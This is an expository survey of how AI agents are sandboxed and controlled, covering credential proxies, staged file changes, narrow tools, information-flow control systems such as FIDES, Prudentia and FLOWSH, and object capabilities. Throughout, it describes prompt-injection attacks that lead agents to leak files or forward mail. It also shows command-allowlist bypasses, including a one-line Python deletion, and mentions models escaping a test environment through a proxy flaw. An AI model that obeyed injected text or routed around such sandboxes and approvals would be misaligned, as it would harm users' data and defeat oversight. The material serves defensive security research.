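A stolen access token can be useful to an attacker long after the agent's session ends, and from any computer. The remedy is to keep the token outside the sandbox and have a proxy use it on the agent's behalf. Claude Code on the web does this for GitHub, a site that hosts code repositories. Each session runs in a virtual machine at Anthropic, and a push goes through these steps:

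1. Git, inside the virtual machine, sends the push to a proxy along with a short-lived credential for that session.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request.
3. If both pass, the proxy attaches the user's real GitHub credential and forwards the push.

Code that takes over the virtual machine can find only the session's credential. How much damage a push can do depends on the proxy's check on pushes, which Anthropic has changed. In the design from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the proxy allowed pushes only to the configured branch. The agent could put bad code on its own branch but couldn't overwrite the team's main branch.

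Anthropic's current security documentation describes a looser check. The proxy now rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. GitHub decides which branches the session may update by applying the repository's protection rules to the user's account, and if that account can bypass a rule, so can the session. Whether an agent can push to the main branch therefore depends on those rules and the user's permissions. A company that relies on this boundary has to check its GitHub settings, because the proxy no longer enforces it.

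Hiding a token from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a cloud session can access any repository that the connected GitHub account can see. A hijacked agent that couldn't steal the token could still use it through the proxy to fetch the user's other private repositories.

Checking requests helps even when the agent holds the token. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the user pastes a valid GitHub token into the conversation and asks Claude Code to push a script. The push fails because the sandbox's default policy permits only reading from GitHub, so its proxy blocks the write. A careful design therefore checks requests to prevent misuse and also keeps the token outside the sandbox to prevent theft.

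A proxy can also check whose credential a request carries. After researchers showed that Claude Cowork could be tricked into uploading a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token. A request with the attacker's key now fails, even though its destination is still on the allowlist. This proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer.

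All of this assumes that no copy of the credential exists inside the boundary. Programmers often keep passwords in a project's `.env` file, so giving an agent read-only access to the project can expose the secrets that a proxy is meant to hide. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI gives the set-up scripts secrets they may need to install software, then removes those secrets before the agent starts. That works as long as the scripts don't save a secret to a file.

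### Delaying and undoing changes

Isolation does little to protect the files an agent is supposed to edit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a separate file layer that can protect them by delaying the agent's changes. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version elsewhere and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its changes as if they were real and can keep working with them, but it can't commit them to the real files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them.

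YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command did. Its developers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With YoloFS, the original files survived every time. The agent noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot in 8 tasks, but accepted the damage as normal in the other 3. In one of those 3, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made odd changes easy to spot, so agents would probably catch fewer of them in real projects.

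In the 3 missed cases, the harmful changes are in the list of staged changes, and they take effect if the user commits without reading it. Staging therefore still relies on a reviewer, but the reviewer checks one list of results instead of many commands. This is better because a deleted folder is much easier to recognise in a list of changes than in the command `make package`.

Version control offers a weaker form of undo. Git can restore earlier versions of the files it tracks, but not files outside the repository, ignored files, or uncommitted work. An agent with ordinary write access can also delete the history. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected incidents and demonstrated attacks, and 40% of those with a known outcome involved some permanent loss. *Steerability via constraints* avoids this by giving the agent read-only access to the original repository. The agent works in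 a copy it makes and cannot write back to the original.

Claude Cowork has a simpler option, a folder in which the agent can read and write files but not delete them. This gives only limited protection, because the agent can still replace a report's contents with an empty page. In the same collection, agents did harm by overwriting files in 44% of cases and by deleting them in 39%.

Delay doesn't work as well outside the file system. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a file layer in which an agent tries several solutions in parallel, each in its own copy of the files. The system keeps the first successful attempt's changes and discards the rest. But if three attempts each send an email, the recipient gets all three, and discarding two attempts doesn't recall their emails. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that their system doesn't reverse network traffic. They suggest holding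 each attempt's outside actions in a buffer, releasing them if the system keeps that attempt and dropping them otherwise.

A buffer works for messages that don't need an immediate reply, such as an email, which the agent can leave as a draft while it carries on. But when the agent downloads a library or queries a website, its next step depends on the reply, so the request has to go out right away. That request may carry private data, which can't be taken back once sent. Reading a secret can't be undone either, because the secret can turn up in anything the agent later writes. YoloFS can therefore prompt the user before a command reads a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file instead of the command.

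Network requests have to be allowed or blocked before they are sent. *Sandlock* (2026) lets the user preview and discard file changes, and in the same sandbox it applies network rules that specify in advance which types of request a program may make and to which addresses on a site. A rule could let a program fetch pages but not submit forms. Even a fetch can leak information, though, because the program can write data into the address it requests.

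### Narrow tools

A shell, the program that runs text commands, can be used to do almost anything its user is allowed to do, while a narrow tool does one thing and accepts only a few kinds of input. Suppose an agent answers customers' questions about deliveries. With a general database login, it could read every customer's address or delete the orders table. A read-only login prevents the deletion. A tool that takes an order number and returns that order's delivery date also prevents the agent from reading the addresses, however it phrases its request.

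A narrow tool restricts the agent only if two conditions hold. The tool must check its inputs properly, because an "order number" that it pastes into a database command could itself contain a command. The agent must also have no other route to the database. If it has a shell and the database password, it can bypass the tool.

Narrow rules can turn a destructive action into a proposal. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a system that does this for agents managing Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The system rejects an agent's request to delete a running program, with an instruction to open a change request instead, so that someone can review the deletion before it happens. The rule also covers the obvious substitute, reducing the number of running copies to zero.

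Rules about the text of a command are harder to get right. At OpenAI, engineers' agents can run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` outside the sandbox without approval, because these commands only inspect a Kubernetes system. OpenAI's rules match the beginning of a command, so the rule for `kubectl get` also matches `kubectl get secrets`. That command doesn't harm the servers, but it can retrieve stored passwords unless another rule or the permissions of the engineer's account prevent it.

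An interpreter such as Python destroys the boundary altogether. Suppose a user blocks `rm`, the command that deletes files, and allows any command starting with `python`, since the project's tests are in Python. The agent can then run

`python -c "import os; os.remove('report.txt')"`

and delete the report. The input to `python` is a program, so permission to run it with any input is permission to do anything a program can do. Blocking this particular line wouldn't help, because there are endless ways to write a program that deletes a file.

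Nearly everyone who writes such rules makes this mistake. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. The rules of 5% of active users allowed every command, and those of another 43% allowed an interpreter to run with any input, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice". So about 97% of the users who had written such a rule had allowed practically every command.

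Auto mode ignores these rules and sends the commands to its classifier. It also ignores rules that let a package manager run a project's scripts, since a harmless-looking command like `npm run build` can run any script. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

Removing the shell would close the gap. According to Anthropic, denying Claude Code the entire shell tool hides the tool from the model, whereas a rule against `rm` leaves the rest of the shell available. An agent that answers delivery questions can do without a shell, but a coding agent needs one to run tests, which are themselves programs.

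A coding agent should be free to run any program inside a sandbox, where the kernel limits the effects, and should have narrow tools for whatever must happen outside. For example, a tool for commenting on a GitHub issue could hold the credential itself and accept only the text of the comment. The tool still couldn't detect whether the text contains a secret unless the system also tracked where the text came from. Narrowing a tool also doesn't determine which agent should get it for which task. Object capabilities address this by making the reference to a resource the permission to use it.

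### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic combines these mechanisms differently in three products. The chat service claude.ai runs the model's code on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code and Claude Cowork work with files on the user's computer.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | container with gVisor, on a server | operating-system sandbox for shell commands | virtual machine on the user's computer |
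| Files the code can reach | temporary files that last one session | can change the project; can read most of the computer by default | the folder the user chose and a settings folder |
| What the user must judge | no commands | requests to leave the sandbox, unless a classifier does it | which folder and which connections to share |
| Delay | starting a container | very little | starting a virtual machine |

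Code on claude.ai can do the least harm to a user's computer because it never runs on that computer. It is also the least useful for work on existing projects, since it has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's disk. Most of the remaining danger is to Anthropic's servers and other customers' data.

Claude Code gives the agent the most access and relies most on the user's judgment. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside, and the user has to understand the command to answer well. Anthropic judged that developers could do this but office workers couldn't, so it gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't require users to make decisions about commands. Anthropic may have overestimated developers, since the paid testers blocked few of the dangerous commands.

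The two local designs also differ in who can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get a command run outside it. The first version of Cowork put the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to let a command out. This is about the closest these products have come to a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

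Anthropic changed this design because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It moved the agent's main program to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the code can reach. It also moved out local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give the agent extra tools, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts those tools, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

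Strong isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers, but it can't detect what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of that activity, but concedes that the logs are no substitute for live monitoring.

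## Can the system allow an action by tracking where its data came from?

A fixed list of permitted hosts treats a harmless request for a web page the same as one with a password written into its address. If the host is on the list, the second request leaks the password, and if it isn't, the agent can't read the page. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a fixed rule is either insecure or too restrictive. Whether the request is safe depends on what the agent read before making it.

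Information-flow control decides whether to allow an action by tracking where its data came from. The system labels data as it comes in, passes the labels on to whatever the agent makes from the data, and checks them before an action takes effect. If the labels satisfy the rules, the action runs without review. Otherwise, the system blocks it or asks a person. Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics in 1976, and several research groups have recently applied it to agents, the most active of them at Microsoft.

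### Two labels and two rules

Each piece of data usually gets two labels. The first shows whether the data is trusted, meaning that no attacker could have written it. The user's request is trusted, while a stranger's email or a public web page is untrusted. The second lists who may read the data.

Anything made from several pieces of data inherits the stricter label of each kind. A mixture of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a design document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read its budget. If an agent summarises both, the permitted readers of the summary are

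$$\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}, \text{Carla}\} \cap \{\text{Ben}, \text{Carla}, \text{Dev}\} = \{\text{Ben}, \text{Carla}\}$$

Ana can't have it because it might reveal the budget, and Dev can't have it because it might reveal the design.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two basic rules. Under the trust rule, an agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. Under the reader rule, an agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The trust rule stops prompt injection, while the reader rule only limits what a successful injection can leak.

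Many systems allow an action that only sends data if it satisfies either rule. For example, a user may want to send the design document to an outside lawyer who isn't on the list of readers. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, the system allows the message, on the assumption that the user intended it. An attacker can't use this exception, because their instructions arrive in untrusted text.

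Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails for a manager, and one of the emails tells the agent to forward the user's mail to an attacker. Once the agent has read that email, none of its later actions count as based only on trusted data. Forwarding the mail to the attacker would break both rules. Sending the summary would still satisfy the reader rule if the manager is allowed to read all the emails. Otherwise, it would need approval.

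### Using text without reading it

Once an agent reads one untrusted email, a system that tracks where data came from restricts everything the agent does afterwards. A language model's next action can depend on anything in its context (the text it works from), and nobody can reliably trace which words influenced it, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists finer labelling of a model's context as an open challenge.

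The programmer Simon Willison proposed a way around this in 2023, which is to split the agent into two models. The planner chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. A request to summarise three emails and post the summary to a colleague then goes as follows:

1. The planner asks for the emails. The system stores them in a variable, and the planner gets only the variable's name.
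2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The system stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner posts the second variable to the colleague, without having read it.

The decision to post and the choice of recipient are both trusted because the planner took them from the user's request. A malicious email can make the summary false or empty, but it can't add an action or change the recipient.

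Two well-known systems combine this split with labels. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the planner writes the plan as a restricted Python program. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, chooses its actions one at a time. Its planner can open a variable when it has to, but doing so restricts its later actions. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

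Some tasks can't be planned without using the content of the text. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the next step depends on whether the email proposes one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on the answer, since one bit is too small to hold an instruction. An attacker can still change the answer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering, because the attacker chooses among actions that the plan already permits. Untrusted values can also do harm when the plan is correct. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer that uses an account number supplied by an attacker. A policy can prevent this by requiring a trusted account number, but then the agent has to ask someone before paying an invoice that arrives by email.

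Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. With the model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES. But FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works. The labels can't show whether the user wants the agent to follow the instructions in a particular file, so someone has to tell it.

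### One endorsement for ten approvals

A person can permit an action by approving it directly or by vouching for the data it depends on. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on top of FIDES that can ask for either. In the paper's example, a harmless but untrusted email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. If the agent simply reads the email, the user must approve all ten actions. If the user vouches for the email first, the system relabels it as trusted, and the agent does all ten without asking again.

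The user's one approval now covers every task on the list. If an attacker has added an item and the user overlooks it, that item runs without another prompt, whereas separate approvals would have given the user a second chance to notice it. But a list of tasks is easier to judge than a series of commands, and a user who has only one thing to read may read it. Nobody has yet tested whether users miss more harmful actions when they approve one list or when they approve each command separately.

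Prudentia also tells the planner which rules apply to each tool and makes it write a plan before it opens a variable. If no consequential action will follow, the planner can read the variable's text without asking for an endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues don't let users give the same blanket approval for releasing private data. Users approve each of those actions individually, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the occasion.

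Earlier tests had counted a task as failed if it needed a human decision. Kolluri and colleagues instead count the decisions. Let $v_i$ be the number of approvals and endorsements that the agent needs on task $i$, out of $n$ tasks. Their two measures are

$$\text{total approvals} = \sum_{i\,\text{completed}} v_i \qquad\quad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with } v_i \le k}{n}$$

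TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes on its own, and TCR with no limit on $k$ is the ordinary completion rate. The total number of approvals leaves out failed tasks, on the grounds that a person would have stopped them. An agent can therefore lower its total by failing the tasks that need many approvals, so the two measures have to be read together.

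On AgentDojo with GPT-5, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Agent | Total approvals | Completed with none | Completed with at most one | Completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

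That is a fall from about seven approvals per ten completed tasks to about one. The gain depends heavily on the model. With the smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, the agent that always asks needed 2.5 to 2.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES. It needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed 42.5% of tasks on its own, compared with 50.3%. Running Prudentia on GPT-4o also cost 4 to 10 times as much as running the simple agent with labels, though only 4 to 6 cents per task.

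Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and the discussion site Reddit, and no attack succeeded with any of four models. The agent that always asks needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task, and when nobody checked its actions, attacks diverted it in 15–61% of cases. But WASP has only two user tasks, writing a comment and upvoting a post, and the planner can do both without reading anything other people wrote. The result therefore shows only how well the method works on tasks that never depend on untrusted text.

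### Watching what a command does

An email tool has a known effect, so the system can check the labels before the tool runs. A shell command may start a script that opens any file and contacts any server. FLOWSH, the shell that Kim and colleagues built, therefore tracks the command while it runs:

1. FLOWSH starts the command in a sandbox and gives it the labels of the agent's context.
2. When the command, or any program it starts, opens a file or connects to a server, FLOWSH adds the labels of that source.
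3. Before a network request leaves, a proxy checks the labels collected so far against the destination. If the request breaks the rules, the proxy doesn't send it, and the agent can ask for approval to try again.
4. File changes go into a separate layer. When the command ends, FLOWSH applies them if the rules allow it. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or reject them all together.
5. FLOWSH stores labels with the files themselves, so a command in a later session inherits them.

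In one FLOWSH example, a user asks an agent to find research related to a private project. The agent can search and download papers without prompting the user, but one paper contains a hidden instruction to install a certain package and run it on the project's design document. When the agent, having read the paper, tries to install the package into a protected folder and run it, FLOWSH asks the user for approval and identifies the protected files and the possible leak. A sandbox that permits everything would allow the attack, while one that blocks access to confidential files would prevent the agent from comparing the research with the project, as the user wanted.

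Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with ordinary sandboxes on 17 office and research tasks of their own and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They ran each task three times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Each system required approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. The lax and standard sandboxes required approval for every shell command, because the lax one permits everything and the standard one, modelled on Claude Code's settings, can still leak data to permitted hosts.

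| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task than the lax sandbox, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, where 152 of its 181 completed runs needed no approvals. The completion rate fell by 7.9 percentage points on office tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. Part of that loss comes from the prototype rather than the rules, because FLOWSH ends all programs when a command finishes, and 21 of the 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs needed a background program, such as a server.

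These ratios compare how many approvals each system needs to provide the same security guarantee, so they don't predict how many prompts a user of today's products would save. Claude Code, for example, doesn't require approval for every command inside its sandbox, because Anthropic accepts the risk of leaks through permitted hosts.

Kim and colleagues also ran 19 attack scenarios. Once the malicious text reached the model, they let the attacker dictate the model's output, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injection. The text reached the model in 45 runs with FLOWSH, and in 39 of them the run's first approval request was for the attack. On average, the approver had to answer 1.2 requests to block the attack, compared with 4.1 under the lax sandbox.

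Most real tasks contain no attack, though, and FLOWSH still makes about 1.2 requests per harmless office task. If one task in a thousand contained an attack, a user would see over a thousand harmless requests for each harmful one. That is far fewer than the roughly 6,700 under the lax sandbox, but harmful requests would still be so rare that people would probably miss many attacks.

With no human to approve actions, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks that reached a model and completed 58.8% of the office runs and 61.8% of the Terminal-Bench runs. The standard sandbox completed more, 76.5% and 64.8%, but let 3 of 39 attacks through. FLOWSH completed all 18 office runs that used only trusted data, but just 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data. An unattended agent can therefore do a good deal of programming under these rules, but much less of the office work that mixes private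 files with other people's messages.

### Labels for web pages

Browsers present two more problems. A single page can hold the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number, and a single click can follow a link or place an order. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has website operators label the parts of their pages. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust to do this, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. A click on a listed site might use the user's account, so it must satisfy the trust rule. On other sites, SPIDES assumes the user has no account, so a click can only send data and satisfying either rule is enough.

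Zverev and colleagues built 28 interlinked websites to test this, with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. Across five models, SPIDES completed 67–86% of the tasks on average and blocked every attack. It needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, while a rival system, SOPGuard, needed 0.22. But SOPGuard checks only whether data moves from one site to another, and 53–73% of the attacks succeeded against it. In one attack, a private message told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile on the same site. SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the agent published the address in all 25 runs. In an ordinary task that required checking a price on a second site, SOPGuard asked for approval 33 times in 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in 4 of the runs.

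### Wrong labels and trusted mistakes

All these results assume correct labels, which the researchers supplied themselves. On real websites, site operators would have to add the labels SPIDES needs, and they have not yet done so. Zverev and colleagues expect this to be similar to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. But if an operator on the user's list labels nothing, the site's data loses protection because SPIDES treats every review there as trusted and every private message as public.

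FLOWSH gives one label to everything from a server, and in the tests it treated package registries as trusted, even though anyone can publish on most public registries. If a user asks for a package that turns out to be malicious, FLOWSH labels its code as trusted. The exception for trusted requests would then let that code send private files anywhere, as long as the command reads nothing untrusted.

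Overly strict labels cause the opposite problem, because restrictions accumulate. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that pass data to one another and keep every restriction they pick up. Dividing the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both helped, but no arrangement stopped the restrictions from spreading to other actions. The simulation had no way to lift a restriction, so it shows why endorsement is needed. Endorsement brings back human judgment. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues (2026) argue that such deliberate relaxations are what a reviewer must scrutinise.

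Information can leak even when no labelled data leaves the system. Suppose an agent opens one public page if a medical result is positive and another if it is negative. Neither request contains the result, but whoever runs the pages can work it out. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would block nearly every outward action once an agent has handled private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example in which a secret leaks because labels follow the data but not the choice between branches.

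The approvers in these experiments were also simulated, and they accepted every harmless request and refused every attack. Kim and colleagues say it is still unverified whether seeing a command's effects and data sources helps real people decide. The answer seems to matter a great deal, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

Finally, a harmful request can consist entirely of trusted data. These systems treat the user's input as trusted, so they would do the same with the prompt that a researcher at Anthropic got a colleague to paste into Claude Code. If the cloud credentials requested in the prompt were also labeled as trusted, the exception for trusted requests would allow the agent to send them out. Kim and colleagues note that an administrator can remove this exception and apply the reader rule to every message, though this requires more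 approvals.

Removing the exception wouldn't prevent mistakes that don't send data anywhere. If an agent misreads its user's instruction and deletes branches from a shared repository, the action satisfies both rules because the instruction is trusted and no data leaves. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. A user who relies on approvals to catch the agent's own errors would still have to review many of the actions that Prudentia lets through.

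## How do object capabilities limit what an agent can do?

In an object-capability system, a program starts with no access to anything and can act only on things it holds a reference to. An agent that misreads its instructions therefore can't delete branches from a shared repository unless someone has given it access to the delete function. With that access, it can delete them without breaking any rule about where its data came from.

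Most operating systems don't rely on object capabilities. When a program on Unix asks to open a file, it supplies the file's name, and the system checks whether the user account running the program may open it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Any program the user starts can use whatever the user's account can use, so a coding agent without a sandbox can open any of the user's files by naming it.

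An object capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. A program without a reference to the password file can't open it, even if it knows the file's name. Miller and colleagues point out that a program in an object-capability system can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach. The common comparison of capabilities to keys leaves out this restriction, since a person can give a copy of a key to anyone.

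The term "capability" dates from Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, which describes a design for computers that run many users' programs at once. Each running program has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. A program can also start a subordinate program, for instance to test new code. According to Levy's history *Early Capability Architectures*, the subordinate's list starts empty, and the program that started it can add only capabilities from its own list. MIT built the first such system on a PDP-1 computer, which students used until the mid-1970s.

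In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) applied the idea to programming languages. Many programs already consist of objects, small bundles of data and code that send each other messages along references. If objects can affect things only through these references, the references can also serve as permissions. The language must then prevent code from forging references, looking inside other objects or communicating through shared global variables. Java falls short because any code can reach certain powerful system classes just by naming them.

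Under these rules, an object can get a reference to another object in only four ways. It can have the reference from the start, create the other object, receive the reference from its own creator, or receive it in a message from an object that already holds references to both. Two groups of objects with no link between them can therefore never become linked.

### The confused deputy

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) shared by many customers. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler kept statistics in its own directory, so the staff had allowed it to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

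One customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place to write debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler was allowed to write to the file's directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no right to change the file, but the compiler used its own right to do so on the customer's behalf. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

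Checking file names would not have fixed this. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in its directory, because some users might have legitimate reasons to write there. A list of forbidden names would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

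With capabilities, the customer passes a reference to the output file along with the request. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no reference to it. The compiler uses the customer's reference for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, and never has to look up a name or determine whose authority applies.

An agent with a broad login is vulnerable to Hardy's confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes prompt injection as a version of this problem, in which untrusted text gets the agent to use the user's authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their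 contents. The agent could do this because its access token covered every repository the user could access.

Capabilities protect a compiler better than they protect an agent. The compiler's code determines which reference it uses for which purpose, whereas a language model makes that choice each time, and an attacker can influence it. Injected text can't contain a reference, so it can't give the agent access to a private repository, but it can still cause the agent to misuse a reference it already holds. The choice of which references to give the agent therefore matters a great deal.

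### A mailbox reduced to one thread

Suppose a user wants an agent to help answer a supplier's email. With the mailbox login, the agent could read years of correspondence, delete it, or send messages to anyone. In a capability system, the mail program instead creates a new object for the task and gives the agent access only to that object. The object holds a reference to the mailbox but supports only two operations. `read` returns the text of one email thread, and `draft` saves a reply addressed to the people already in that thread.

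If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward all the user's invoices, the agent can't obey, because it has no reference that would let it read another thread or send anything. The only action left to review is sending the draft, and the user reviews it by reading the draft.

The thread object is an example of narrowing, which puts a weaker object in front of a stronger one. Revocation uses a similar technique, which David Redell described in 1974. Nobody can take a reference back once another program holds it, so the mail program gives the agent a reference to a forwarder, which passes messages on to the thread object. The mail program keeps a switch for the forwarder and turns it off after the user sends the reply. The agent still holds its reference, but the forwarder no longer passes messages on.

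The agent can also delegate some of its access. To have a sub-agent summarise the thread, it can create a weaker object that accepts only `read` and pass the sub-agent a reference to it. The agent can't grant more access than it has. When the mail program turns the switch off, the sub-agent loses access too, because its object works through the same forwarder.

Revocation doesn't erase what either agent has already read. And if `read` returned live objects, such as an attachment that the agent could edit, the agent could still use them after revocation, because its references to them would bypass the forwarder. Miller solves this second problem with a membrane, which wraps every object that passes through it in its own forwarder and controls all the forwarders with one switch.

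### Reading the worst case from the graph

The references form a graph, with an arrow from each object to everything it can send messages to:

```
agent ------------------------> forwarder --> thread object --> mailbox
  |                                 ^
  v                                 |
sub-agent --> read-only object -----+
```

Looking only at the agent's own arrows understates what it can do. It has no arrow to the mailbox, but its drafts end up there. A more cautious method is to follow every arrow and assume that each object passes on everything it can. The agent can reach the mailbox through two other objects, so under this assumption it could read and delete all the mail. This method doesn't miss any danger, but it would reject a good design.

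The useful answer comes from following the arrows and also reading the code of the objects along the way. The thread object reads one thread and saves drafts, so the agent can do no more than that. Miller arranges these answers by size:

$$\text{what the agent will be able to do} \subseteq \text{limit from graph and code} \subseteq \text{limit from graph alone}$$

Nobody can compute the first set exactly, since it depends on how every program will behave, including the agent. The middle one assumes nothing about the agent or the sub-agent, so it holds even if an attacker controls both. The worst they can do to the mailbox is fill the drafts folder with text of the attacker's choosing. (Miller's analysis leaves out covert channels, such as signalling by the timing of messages.)

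The graph also shows a reviewer where to look. The agent's behaviour is unpredictable, but the mailbox is safe from it if three pieces of code are correct: the thread object, the forwarder, and the part of the mail program that creates them and hands out references. A bug in the thread object that let the agent choose the thread would expose all the mail. The reviewer should also check whether anything else has a reference that can send mail. A reviewer can check all this ordinary code before the agent starts, as outside reviewers did for Miller's own capability software.

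### A team of agents on the seL4 kernel

Such a graph is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was the only way out. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) therefore runs agents on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that controls every access through capabilities. For certain configurations, machine-checked proofs show that the kernel's code meets its specification. Anderson's panel wanted something close to this in 1972, a monitor small enough to analyse completely.

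Alhindi built an accounts team for an imaginary firm, with five agents and five tools, each isolated from the others. Each agent has a separate capability for each function it may call, so the approval agent can approve payments but not make them, and the payment agent can make them but not approve them. The kernel marks every call with a number that identifies the caller. A hijacked agent therefore can't write to the firm's ledger under another agent's name.

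All the capabilities are fixed before the system starts, so a program can check the whole team in advance. Alhindi's check uses the Rule of Two, a guideline from Meta. It says that an agent should not combine all three of the following: reading untrusted input, access to private data, and the power to change something or send it out. Let $R(U)$ be the agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and $R(P)$ the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

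$$\text{some agent in } R(U) \cap R(P) \text{ can change something or send it out.}$$

| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Powers to change things | Rule of Two within the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | supplier email | none | none | keeps it |
| Invoice | none | firm's records | write to ledger | breaks it |
| Coordinator | none | bank status | change payees, stop agents, write to ledger | breaks it |
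| Approval | none | firm's records | approve payments, write to ledger | breaks it |
| Payment | none | bank status | make payments, write to ledger | breaks it |

Each agent follows the rule when checked alone. But the email agent passes text to the invoice agent, which passes it to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, which the approval and payment agents read. A supplier's email can therefore influence an agent that makes payments, even though that agent can't open the inbox.

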